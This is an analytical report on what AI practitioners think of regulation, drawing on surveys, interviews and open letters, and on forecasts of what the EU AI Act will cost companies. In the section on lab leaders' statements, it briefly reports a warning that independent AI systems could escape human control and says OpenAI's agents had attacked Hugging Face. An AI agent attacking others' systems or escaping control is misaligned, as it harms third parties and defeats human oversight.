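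In September 2025, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, presented charts of German firms' survey answers. One proposal put to the firms was to do without new AI rules for ten years to strengthen the European economy in global competition. This wording favors agreement because it names a benefit of having no new rules but none of the risks, so a firm that agreed may have been endorsing a strong economy rather than a pause on new rules.

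EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (March 2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting of AI. Like "too much" in Solvd's question, "exhaustive" implies excess, since it describes more checking than most products need. A leader who insists on thorough testing could answer honestly and still be among the 85%.

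Pollsters can also inflate a figure by counting people who have only considered doing something together with those who have done it. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The same article cites European Commission research which found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of start-ups backed by venture capital had relocated their headquarters for any reason.

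### Who paid and who answered

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because it chooses whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to publicize. A law requiring companies to document their high-risk AI, for example, would give them a reason to buy Collibra's software. Collibra's polls found strong support for such a law, and its chief executive used the 2024 results to argue that America would lose the AI race in the long term without regulation.

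Trade associations that campaign against EU rules have the opposite interest, and they report the opposite problem. ACT, an association of app developers, reports that regulation delayed launches for nearly 60% of the developers it surveyed in the EU and UK, and that more than a third had to remove or downgrade features. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, which covers the same survey, adds that 60% of the European developers had made no such changes. It is fair to say either that over a third cut features or that most kept them, but a trade association is more likely to put the first in its summary.

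The ACT poll still deserves some weight because the developers were reporting what had happened to their own products. But they may have been wrong about the cause. Small companies delay launches for many reasons, and a developer who has just read several questions about regulation may be quick to blame it.

Pew, which has nothing to sell, also found a majority worried about too little regulation. This suggests that the support in Collibra's and MITRE's polls is real, even where the sponsor had an interest in the result. But Pew's majority was 56%, compared with 75% to 91% in the other two polls. Part of the gap probably comes from the format. MITRE asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. Pew presented worries about too much and too little regulation together and rotated their order.

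Another part of the gap may come from differences in the respondents' jobs. Collibra's respondents were all directors or more senior, and many were responsible for data or privacy. The title of ITPro's article on the results, *American tech workers want AI regulation*, could easily make readers picture programmers, who may have less to gain from a new law than privacy directors do. MITRE's "tech experts" had to work in technology and follow it closely, but they did not have to work on AI.

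Company size also matters. Solvd polled only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and 74% of NTT DATA's respondents worked at organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Companies this large can spread fixed compliance costs over many customers, which makes it easier for their executives to welcome regulation, especially if it burdens smaller competitors more. The European trade associations' polls, which report the most harm, mainly surveyed small firms.

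These polls cannot show whether company size drives opinion, because size, continent and sponsor all change together. The polls of large companies are American or global and come from vendors, while the polls of small companies are European and come from lobby groups. To separate these influences, one neutral pollster would have to ask large and small firms on both sides of the Atlantic the same question.

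### Has opinion moved since 2024?

Pew, UCL, and Baldwin and colleagues all collected their answers between June and October 2024. Their agreement makes us more confident about what practitioners thought then, but the rules have changed since, so we can't infer from it what practitioners think at the end of 2026.

The later polls don't show a clear trend. Collibra found 76% support in July 2024 and 90% in February 2026, but the questions differed. The 2024 question concerned federal regulation in general, while the 2026 question concerned a duty to disclose and document high-risk systems. People often find a specific, modest duty easier to support than regulation in the abstract. In 2026, 90% also backed a national framework for regulating AI, but some of them may have wanted it to replace a patchwork of state laws, which could mean less regulation for their company. The polls show only that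 support among such managers was high both times.

Solvd polled another 500 technology chiefs in December 2025, but the main findings listed in Solvd (2026) don't mention regulation, so the 87% from its earlier poll has no published update.

Surveys of governance professionals cover their organisations more than the law. In spring 2024, IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, found that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the AI Act if their organisation's privacy team was in charge of AI governance. A year later, IAPP's research director and a policy director at Credo AI, which sells governance software, argued in the foreword to IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) that sound governance lets companies move faster in the longer term. Their argument supports the trust-and-benefit side of the debate, but they make their living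 from AI governance, and the argument concerns companies' own governance more than legal duties.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related professions. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026), a preview of the results, reports that only 18% worked at organisations that require staff to disclose substantial use of AI in their work and enforce the requirement, while 32% said there was no such requirement. A former chair of ISACA described the period as one of rapid change "with few rules or restrictions". This description suggests that regulation does not weigh heavily on the profession, and that many people who give opinions on AI rules in 2026 still have little experience of following any.

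European businesses complain more about regulation. EY (2026) reported that 45% of European entrepreneurs named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to getting value from AI, while 53% named data privacy concerns. The survey also found that 63% considered bureaucracy and complex regulation the biggest barrier to entrepreneurship, but that category goes beyond AI rules to include things like tax forms and building permits.

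A month later, CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) reported that 45% of EU technology founders had paused or cancelled features and 58% had delayed entering another EU country. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, published the results while EU governments were negotiating over simpler digital rules. Its questions covered overlapping rules of all kinds, so the figures don't separate founders held up by the AI Act from those held up by privacy or consumer law.

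These results need not mean that European opinion has become more negative since 2024, because business groups in Europe were reporting pessimism about the Act long before anyone had to comply with it. Before the Act passed, KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, published a survey in which 73% of venture capital investors expected the law to make European AI start-ups less competitive.

At most, the later polls show that American managers still favoured government rules in 2025 and early 2026, and that European founders still complained about them. It is not known whether the typical developer or researcher has changed their mind. Pew could find out fairly cheaply by putting its 2024 question, unchanged, to this year's speakers at the same 21 conferences.

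## What reasons do practitioners give in interviews and open letters?

Interviews are better than surveys for finding out why practitioners disagree, because a developer can explain which rule she means, what it made her do and why she supports it anyway, rather than choosing between answers someone else wrote. But each interview study covers too few people to show how common a view is.

### Who the interviewers spoke to

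Hacker, Kilian and Costas asked companies, business associations and civil society groups what they thought of the EU AI Act for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025). Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed developers for *European AI Standards* (2025) about the technical standards that will detail the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues held hour-long interviews about data, ethics and compliance for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025). Wang and Groth studied how people keep data good enough for both engineers and regulators in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026).

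An older study, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), covers people who signed the "pause letter". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published the letter in March 2023, calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

| Study | Who took part | When | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and colleagues | 15 interviews and a workshop of 15 people | Sept–Oct 2025 | To cover different sectors and firm sizes, with help from the German AI Association's networks |
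| Kilian and colleagues | 23 European organisations, including Mistral and Helsing | Published March 2025 | Organisations that intended to follow the high-risk standards |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK | Published 2025 | Through the researchers' professional networks |
| Wang and Groth | 14 practitioners in the EU | April–Dec 2025 | Through professional networks and AI events; all had some experience of compliance |
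| Struckman and Kupiec | 37 replies; 21 signatories interviewed | Spring 2023 | Emails to 143 people, mostly early signatories |

Robert Kilian co-wrote both studies of the AI Act. He sits on the board of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems. The association's members would gain from lighter requirements, but CertifAI could gain from stricter ones, so it is hard to say which way his interests would bias the work.

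Many of the people who spoke to Hacker and colleagues let the researchers name their companies. Someone who speaks for BMW in print is giving something close to a corporate position. McCormack and colleagues published no names, and their participants made less flattering admissions, such as that staff whose bonuses depend on a certificate have a reason to lie to get it. However, none of the 15 participants was a machine learning engineer, and six worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security.

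### Unclear duties and distant lawmakers

Companies told Hacker and colleagues that they could not tell what the Act required of them. Sejal Tolksdorf of Regulatory Pathfinder asked whether a product was banned, high-risk or low-risk, since the answer affects its budget, its schedule and how long it takes to sell. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, did not know who would audit the firm or which tasks it could postpone to spend more on innovation. In McCormack and colleagues' interviews, five of the 15 participants were confused about the Act's effects, and 11 mentioned a lack of standards for trustworthy AI.

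Evidence outside the interviews supports this complaint. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* sorted 628 German AI start-ups into the Act's risk categories. Missing details made this hard even for human reviewers, and the share of high-risk start-ups was well above what the European Commission had originally assumed. TechRound's *Experts Comment* reports that the Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 to clarify which uses count as high-risk. By late May it had published draft guidelines for consultation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

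People who called the duties unclear in 2025 had good reason, but like NTT DATA's executives, they were complaining about clarity rather than strictness. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, and it is hard to avoid in a law that covers both hiring software and surgical robots. Kilian and colleagues explain that legislators kept the high-risk requirements abstract and left the details to standards, which industry experts draft.

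Smaller developers may not engage with the AI Act enough to find its duties unclear. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) found that developers on Hugging Face rarely refer to the Act. When they do, they mostly write about who is responsible for compliance and seldom about how to achieve it. Some may not know that the Act applies to them, while others may have checked and found that it doesn't. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that small firms and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, and that a market has developed for software that claims to interpret it for them.

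Some practitioners also argue that lawmakers do not understand the technology or the business. An SAP representative told Hacker and colleagues that the Commission often ignores how companies and their customers deal with each other. BMW gave the more specific example of a company that takes a general-purpose model and trains it further. Past a certain threshold, that company can become responsible for duties such as having a copyright policy, although only the original developer knows what went into the model. Under recital 109 of the Act, such a company's duties should cover only its own modification, which weakens the example. It is still better evidence of a drafting problem than a general remark about ignorant politicians, because readers can check it against the law.

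Michael Kolain, head of policy at a German digital rights organisation, had watched the negotiations and attributed the Act's technical shortcomings to time pressure and political compromise. Even legislators who understand a technology well may accept an awkward clause to win a vote.

Some people who doubt lawmakers' competence still want them to act on AI. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT who signed the pause letter, expected the US government to mess up AI policy but told Struckman and Kupiec that this was "better than ignoring it". Many of the experts the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2024 seem to have held both views.

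### Paperwork and duplication

A data scientist at a large bank told Wang and Groth about spending weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explains the team's technical work in plain language. Some people who spoke to McCormack and colleagues saw compliance as an administrative task that distracts teams from their main goals, and said departments tried to leave the documentation to each other.

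The bank's report shows how much skilled time compliance can take, but not how much the AI Act will add, because the Act's high-risk duties did not apply in 2025 and the bank was writing the report for other reasons. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of 15 people, gives a rough idea of the work so far. Seven of them (47%) spent less than ten hours a month working out what laws such as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required and checking that they complied. Most of their organisations were still at an early stage of preparation, so the time may well rise.

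Part of the burden also comes from poor record-keeping. The same data scientist joked that reconstructing the full history of a dataset would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. Existing software could show that someone had changed the data but not why, so staff had to work out the reasons afterwards. A firm that kept good records from the start would have much lighter paperwork and might also find faults in its models sooner, but a firm with messy records faces a real burden early on.

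The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. N26 was complaining about duplicate documents, but the overlap also suggests that the Act requires little that the bank isn't already doing. Whether the overlap burdens the bank depends on whether the authorities accept one set of documents for both purposes. They already have to for most of the duty to run a quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act lets a bank meet by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

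Tiplu's Soeder had a similar worry about medical devices. She hoped the body that already assesses the company's devices would add the Act's requirements to its checklist. Separate assessments, she said, would be extremely burdensome, especially for smaller companies. A government could remove the second procedure she objects to while keeping every safety requirement.

### Conflicting rules and foreign rivals

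Practitioners also complain that laws contradict each other. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Hacker and colleagues that the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that firms need to test a system for discrimination. The AI Act allows such testing under strict conditions, so the conflict is narrower than the alliance suggested. A small firm still has to judge whether it meets the conditions, and it risks a fine if it is wrong.

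Conflicts between national rules can be a reason to support a common law. SAP preferred one European act to 27 national ones, and contrasted this with the United States, where each state was looking into AI in its own way. *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) quotes a practitioner at a large organisation that treats the AI Act as its "base level" and adds "top ups" for countries that require more. A firm that sells in only one country gains little from common rules, which may be one reason multinationals sound more favourable to the Act than start-ups do.

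Carsten Kraus, an entrepreneur, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act would be a good regulation if it bound every country, because it would slow AI down and give society time to adapt. If only Europe regulated, he expected competition from rivals elsewhere to be a disaster for its whole economy.

American and Chinese companies must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, so all companies competing for European customers face the same rules. The disadvantage for European firms is more likely to come from timing. An American start-up can grow at home for years before it deals with the Act, while a European one may have to comply before it signs its first customer. This is an inference from how the law works, and the interviews don't measure how many sales or start-ups Europe loses this way.

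### What supporters hope to gain

Some practitioners support rules because customers ask for assurance. Soeder told Hacker and colleagues that compliance and data protection officers at Tiplu's customers had begun to ask how the company was handling the Act, and that she had seen tenders that required a product to meet all present and future legal requirements. At least in healthcare, then, buyers were asking for assurance, but partly because the Act existed, so the law helped create the demand it is supposed to satisfy. A hospital also learns very little about whether software works from a promise to obey every future law.

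*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that some teams could put more effort into explaining their models' decisions once managers saw that customers wanted explanations.

Customers' attention to regulation can also reduce sales. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the German recruitment company Empion, reported that many users hesitated to adopt AI because they feared breaking the rules later. She said Empion was still closing deals because it could answer their questions. A less prepared competitor might have lost those customers.

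Supporters also argue that rules stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Suppose two companies sell similar hiring software, and testing it for bias costs each €100,000 a year. If customers can't tell whether a supplier has done the tests, a company that skips them can charge less and win customers from the other. A law that makes both companies test removes that advantage. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, raised a similar problem when he told Struckman and Kupiec that AI companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust their rivals to do the same.

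The argument depends on enforcement, which practitioners doubt will be strong. Zerhusen said that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage in 2025, because others could ignore it while no authority was checking. Of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, five thought fines were too low or ineffective, while seven thought fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat. Some considered banning an activity a better deterrent, because companies often treat fines as an acceptable risk. An unenforced law could leave careful firms worse off than no law, since they would pay to comply while their competitors did not.

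The best-documented argument for regulation is that it gives ethics staff leverage with their managers. More than 120 of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. A data scientist at a bank told Wang and Groth that the team wanted to fix a model that performed badly for some groups of people, but the business wanted to keep it live, and the two sides ended up negotiating. In many of the reviewed studies, staff who wanted money or time for ethics work pointed to the legal risk of not doing it. Deng and colleagues conclude that this argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

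That finding deserves more weight than any single interview because it recurs across studies, sectors and years. But the people reporting it usually wanted more resources for their own work, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Staff may also win a budget that ends up funding only a box-ticking exercise. Practitioners in several of the studies feared this and blamed it on a shortage of people and time.

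Some practitioners say that investment is easier when firms know the rules. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe by providing frameworks and an agreed way of doing things. He also mentioned railways, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compared AI with bridge-building.

Aviation has kept innovating for decades under strict safety rules, but that doesn't show the rules caused the innovation, since airlines had their own reasons to want better aircraft. Aviation may also be a poor guide to AI. Everyone notices a plane crash, and investigators can usually find the cause, so regulators can learn from it. When a hiring system wrongly rejects good applicants, the error is much harder to notice and investigate.

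Opponents of the AI Act also invoke certainty. Participants told Hacker and colleagues that compliance costs and legal uncertainty put investors off AI start-ups. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of US-listed companies' annual reports, found that companies disclosed legal risks, including uncertain regulation and the burden of compliance, more widely than any other AI risk. These disclosures are weak evidence of lost investment, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by warning shareholders about everything that might go wrong. Both sides seem to agree that investors want certainty about the rules, but they disagree about whether the Act provides it, and each change to its timetable makes it harder to argue that it does.

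### What signatures can tell us

People who sign an open letter want others to know their opinion, so signatories are unusual almost by definition. They may not even agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he signed the pause letter although he disagreed with almost every line of it. Almost none of the signatories they heard from had much hope for a pause when they signed. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The 50,000 early signatures therefore can't all be counted as votes for a six-month pause.

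In 2024, some employees of AI companies publicly disagreed with their employers over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter supporting it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it following opposition from large technology companies (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*).

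Employees who publicly contradict their employer risk their careers, which is a reason to believe that the signatories meant what they signed, though former employees risked less. The signatories were a small fraction of the people who worked at these companies, and their colleagues may have stayed silent out of disagreement, indifference or caution. The employers had an interest in avoiding new duties, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. OpenAI, for instance, argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which is a version of the complaint about conflicting jurisdictions. Leading researchers took opposite sides, so expertise in the technology does not settle the question.

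In Europe's best-known open letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission in July 2025 to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, and by July 2026 the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

The letter may have helped bring about the delay, but there was a practical case for delay before anyone signed it. In March 2025, Kilian and colleagues reported that firms would have about six months to put the new standards into practice and needed at least twelve. Mistral took part in that study and also signed the letter, so the study and the letter are not fully independent evidence of what European companies thought.

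Opponents of delay answered that industry had helped cause the problem. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that many of the delays were closely linked to economic actors, and that it was somewhat hypocritical of those actors to cause delays and then use them to reopen the whole discussion. Kilian and colleagues found that some interests had more influence than others in the committees that write the standards, which fits Bering's suspicion but doesn't establish that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The charge is also unfair to small firms, which often lack the resources to take part in those committees.

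Public statements by people at the leading laboratories changed in 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that increasingly independent AI systems could escape human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for companies to deliberately pace the development of the most capable models, with outside evaluators working inside the companies and cooperation between governments. They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked for stronger safeguards. President Trump rejected new guardrails because he thought they would benefit China, while Chinese officials saw Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain their country. These objections repeat the argument about foreign rivals, but apply it to countries rather than firms.

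Altman's company, OpenAI, had opposed SB 1047 only two years earlier. He may have become more worried, since by then its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The leading labs could also profit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. His public statements fit both explanations, and both could be true.

### Why practitioners disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from people having different rules in mind. The laboratory chiefs were talking about how fast to build the most powerful models, and N26 was talking about filing similar documents twice. Someone could consistently want both slower development of frontier models and fewer forms for hiring software. Even when companies complained to Hacker and colleagues about the AI Act, they mostly objected to particular duties, deadlines or overlaps, and the researchers found broad support for the law's aims. No study has tested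 this explanation by asking supporters and opponents about the same precisely described rule.

Firm size matters too, and a smaller firm can have more reason both to obey a rule and to resent it. Deng and colleagues found that people at start-ups often recognise the value of checking for bias but have little time for it because their company is struggling to survive. An analyst at a transport company with 500 to 1,000 employees told Wang and Groth that a large GDPR fine could bankrupt the company, which made it extra careful.

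In McCormack and colleagues' interviews, technical staff emphasised weaknesses in the systems themselves, while people in marketing or business development tended to see accountability as the job of outside suppliers or the compliance department. With only 15 participants, this is weak evidence that people's jobs influence which problems they see. Employers presumably influence opinions as well, but the SB 1047 letter shows that staff don't simply repeat their company's position.

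There is little evidence on how practitioners' views differ by region. Deng and colleagues report that European practitioners are consistently more aware of ethical issues in AI and often trace this to EU regulation, though being aware of an issue doesn't mean supporting a law about it. Several studies of practitioners in Asia found more enthusiasm for technological progress and less concern about its risks, but only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia.

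Supporters and opponents of regulation are often the same people, which these explanations do not allow for. Zerhusen, whose company makes the kind of recruitment software that the Act may treat as high-risk, expressed both views to Hacker and colleagues, though a survey would have recorded only one. She said that moderate regulation was definitely a good thing and that documentation had always been part of excellent engineering. She also said that the Act might be one of the most significant obstacles to innovation in European regulation, because nobody can judge a system's risk reliably before knowing how customers will use it.

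## How much does compliance cost, and who bears it?

Nobody has measured what the EU AI Act costs the provider of a high-risk system, because the most expensive duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the Digital Omnibus proposal, states that there were no reliable calculations of what the Act costs businesses. The only figures are forecasts, which range from about €10,000 to about €600,000 for a single firm.

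### What is on the bill

The company that sells CV-sorting software would pay for roughly these things:

| Part of the bill | When the company pays | How much is new for a careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether the system is high-risk | Once, then after major changes | Nearly all of it |
| Technical documentation and instructions | Before launch, then with each update | The legal format more than the content |
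| Checking data and testing for bias | Before launch and at each retraining | Often little |
| Managing risks | Throughout the product's life | Depends on the industry |
| Quality management system | A large sum to set up, then yearly upkeep | Little if it has a suitable one, otherwise nearly all of it |
| Conformity assessment | Before launch, then after major changes | Nearly all of it |
| Monitoring after the sale | Every year | Mainly the reports to authorities |

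The Commission estimated some of these costs in the impact assessment it published with the proposed law in 2021. It estimated that documentation and information for users would cost about €8,000 per high-risk system. Some systems would also need verification that they conform, which would add €3,000 to €7,500. The theoretical maximum, excluding verification, was about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures.

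That sum leaves out the biggest item, a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product, with named people responsible for each. Setting one up from nothing costs between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year, according to *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had calculated costs for the Commission. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading".

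A medical device maker probably already has a quality management system, because existing law requires one, but a ten-person company selling recruitment software probably doesn't. Compliance costs a company closer to €10,000 if it already has such a system and closer to €400,000 if it doesn't.

### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the American think tank ITIF. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) forecast that the proposed Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied in September 2021 because Mueller had used its numbers and, in its view, misread them.

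CEPS estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system if the company wasn't already doing any of the required work. CEPS thinks Mueller probably got €31 billion by multiplying that 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025. The forecast would have to be about €182 billion to produce that figure.

CEPS made two objections. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it took to be 10% of the total, in the middle of the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Most companies also do some of the work anyway, such as making sure their systems are accurate. Applying these corrections one at a time shows how much each matters:

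| Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment | €31 billion |
| 17% of the 10% that is high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| The same, if companies already do half of the work (an invented share) | €1.6 billion |

The Commission estimated compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million a year for verification, for a total of €1 billion to €3 billion over five years. When limited to high-risk systems, Mueller's method gives a result close to the top of that range, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from a single multiplication.

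Mueller defended his figure by saying that it took quality management systems into account. This is a good argument about small firms, but it doesn't justify the total, because only providers of high-risk systems need quality management systems. He also told the reporter, correctly, that the debate depends on what fraction of systems the law will treat as high-risk. His report had counted about 35% of the economy as high-risk by adding up whole sectors, including education and health. CEPS pointed out that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, such as software that grades students, and not everything a school might buy.

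The true share of AI systems that are high-risk is still unknown. The appliedAI Institute's count of German start-ups suggests it is well above the Commission's assumption, though start-ups may build riskier systems than other companies. If the share were 30%, the five-year cost would be €9.3 billion before subtracting the cost of work companies already do. The cost would reach €31 billion only if every AI system in Europe were high-risk and no company were already doing any of the required work.

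CEPS was defending its own study, and it accepted that reasonable people could argue for higher or lower costs. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on that of the Center for Data Innovation, which they called a high-profile US lobbyist. But CEPS was clearly right about the €31 billion figure. The figure has remained in use anyway, including in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

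### Newer figures

Two more precise estimates appeared in the press in October 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but does not name the source document. The estimate covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. In *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) cites the same range from an opinion article by Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, who dated the estimate to April 2026. Haak also cited SQ Magazine, a technology publication, for a cost of about €29,300 per system per year.

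The yearly figure is not official, and the range is second-hand until someone produces the Commission's document. If the range is correct, even the companies with the least new work to do would pay two to four times the 2021 figure of €10,000. A recruitment start-up with no quality management system would pay more.

Trade associations quote much larger sums. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* attributes to the Commission an estimate of up to €319,000 in initial costs for a small or medium-sized firm, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The Commission's cost chapter of November 2025 contains no figures close to these. The €319,000 falls within CEPS's range for setting up a quality management system, so it may describe a company that starts without one.

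CECIMO's statement also mentions studies that put initial compliance costs at €600,000, including certification and staff. Most providers of systems for listed uses would not pay for certification, because they assess their own systems.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, puts the economy-wide cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine. This is more than six times the top of the Commission's range excluding verification costs. For the high-risk duties, the figure is a forecast, like every other total, although the magazine presents it as a current cost.

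### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Suppose a ten-person start-up has revenue of €1 million a year and a large company has €500 million. Each sells one high-risk system and has no quality management system. Each pays €193,000 to set one up, the low end of CEPS's range. Each also pays €17,500 for the high-risk system, which is the Commission's €10,000 plus the highest verification cost of €7,500. From the second year, each pays €71,400 a year for upkeep.

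| Cost | Share of the start-up's revenue | Share of the large company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First year: €210,500 | 21% | 0.04% |
| Each later year: €71,400 | 7% | 0.01% |
| First year with a suitable quality management system already in place: €17,500 | 1.8% | 0.004% |

Cash matters more than revenue to a start-up. If this one spends €80,000 a month, the first-year compliance bill would use up more than two and a half months of its cash, possibly before it has a customer.

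The large company has a further advantage if it sells several systems, because it can spread the cost of one quality management system across all of them, while the start-up has only one product. The first-year cost per system falls from €210,500 with one system to €56,100 with five and €36,800 with ten.

The example exaggerates the difference in one respect, because a large company needs a more elaborate quality management system than a ten-person start-up does. But even if the large company paid ten times as much, its first-year cost would be only 0.4% of revenue. The last row shows that the start-up's problem comes almost entirely from one item. Without it, compliance would cost the start-up roughly a few months of a junior employee's salary.

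A provider can pass part of its compliance costs on to customers such as hospitals and employers by raising its prices. A start-up can do this only if its rivals' costs rise too, and the expense is minor for a rival with €500 million in revenue. Small firms therefore probably absorb more of the cost themselves, through lower profits or slower growth.

Some of the cost falls outside Europe. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act burdens American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. These companies may well pay the largest share of the total cost. But the largest of them would be among the least affected relative to their revenue, and an American start-up would bear about the same cost relative to revenue as a comparable European one.

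### What companies report

In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. The companies chose which sections to answer. Firms that volunteer to comply early have some experience of compliance work, but they are unlikely to be typical.

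The most common complaint, from 75% of respondents, was ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Delays to technical standards came next, at 52.5%. Asked about costs if harmonised standards were missing, 20% expected their costs for high-risk systems to rise by at least 80%, and 27% expected an increase of 20% to 50%.

The Commission also asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms about their difficulties with the Act. The most common was uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules, at 30%, followed by access to standards and guidance, at 18%. Only 12% mentioned a lack of resources, and 8% mentioned bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. The uncertainty fits what practitioners told interviewers about unclear duties. Cost may still matter to small firms, but many may not have worked out what theirs will be, because a firm that doesn't know whether its product is high-risk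 can't tell whether compliance will cost nothing or €200,000.

### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | How the Commission calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to teach staff about AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
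| Postponing the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | Costs are 34% higher without standards |
| Central supervision of some systems | €3.7 million | Public authorities need 62 fewer staff |
| Simpler documentation for "small mid-caps" | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| Ending registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save 2.5 hours of work each |

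More than half of the total comes from the staff-training rule, which has nothing to do with high-risk systems. EAIF (2025), an alliance of European AI associations, had complained that the rule caused severe uncertainty, and 54% of the AI Pact respondents said this uncertainty had cost them extra money even though they were already training people. But the saving of €1,000 per company is the officials' own rough guess. The final law softened the rule instead of abolishing it, so some of the cost will remain.

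The 34% used to estimate the second saving comes from the AI Pact survey and is less reliable than it looks. The average is exactly 34% if one takes the middle of each range of answers, counts "over 80%" as 80%, and treats the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those respondents out would give about 57%. The estimate might therefore be too low, but it is based on very few companies. The saving is also temporary, since standards would end the extra cost whether or not the EU changed the dates.

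The EU kept the registration duty in the last row, as several consumer and civil rights groups had demanded. The duty costs each company €100, a small amount given how much people argued about it.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Some disagreed that they were. The Commission acknowledged that postponing the duties could delay the benefits for people's fundamental rights. Companies may therefore save money partly at the expense of job applicants and borrowers, who wait longer for protection, but nobody has quantified this harm.

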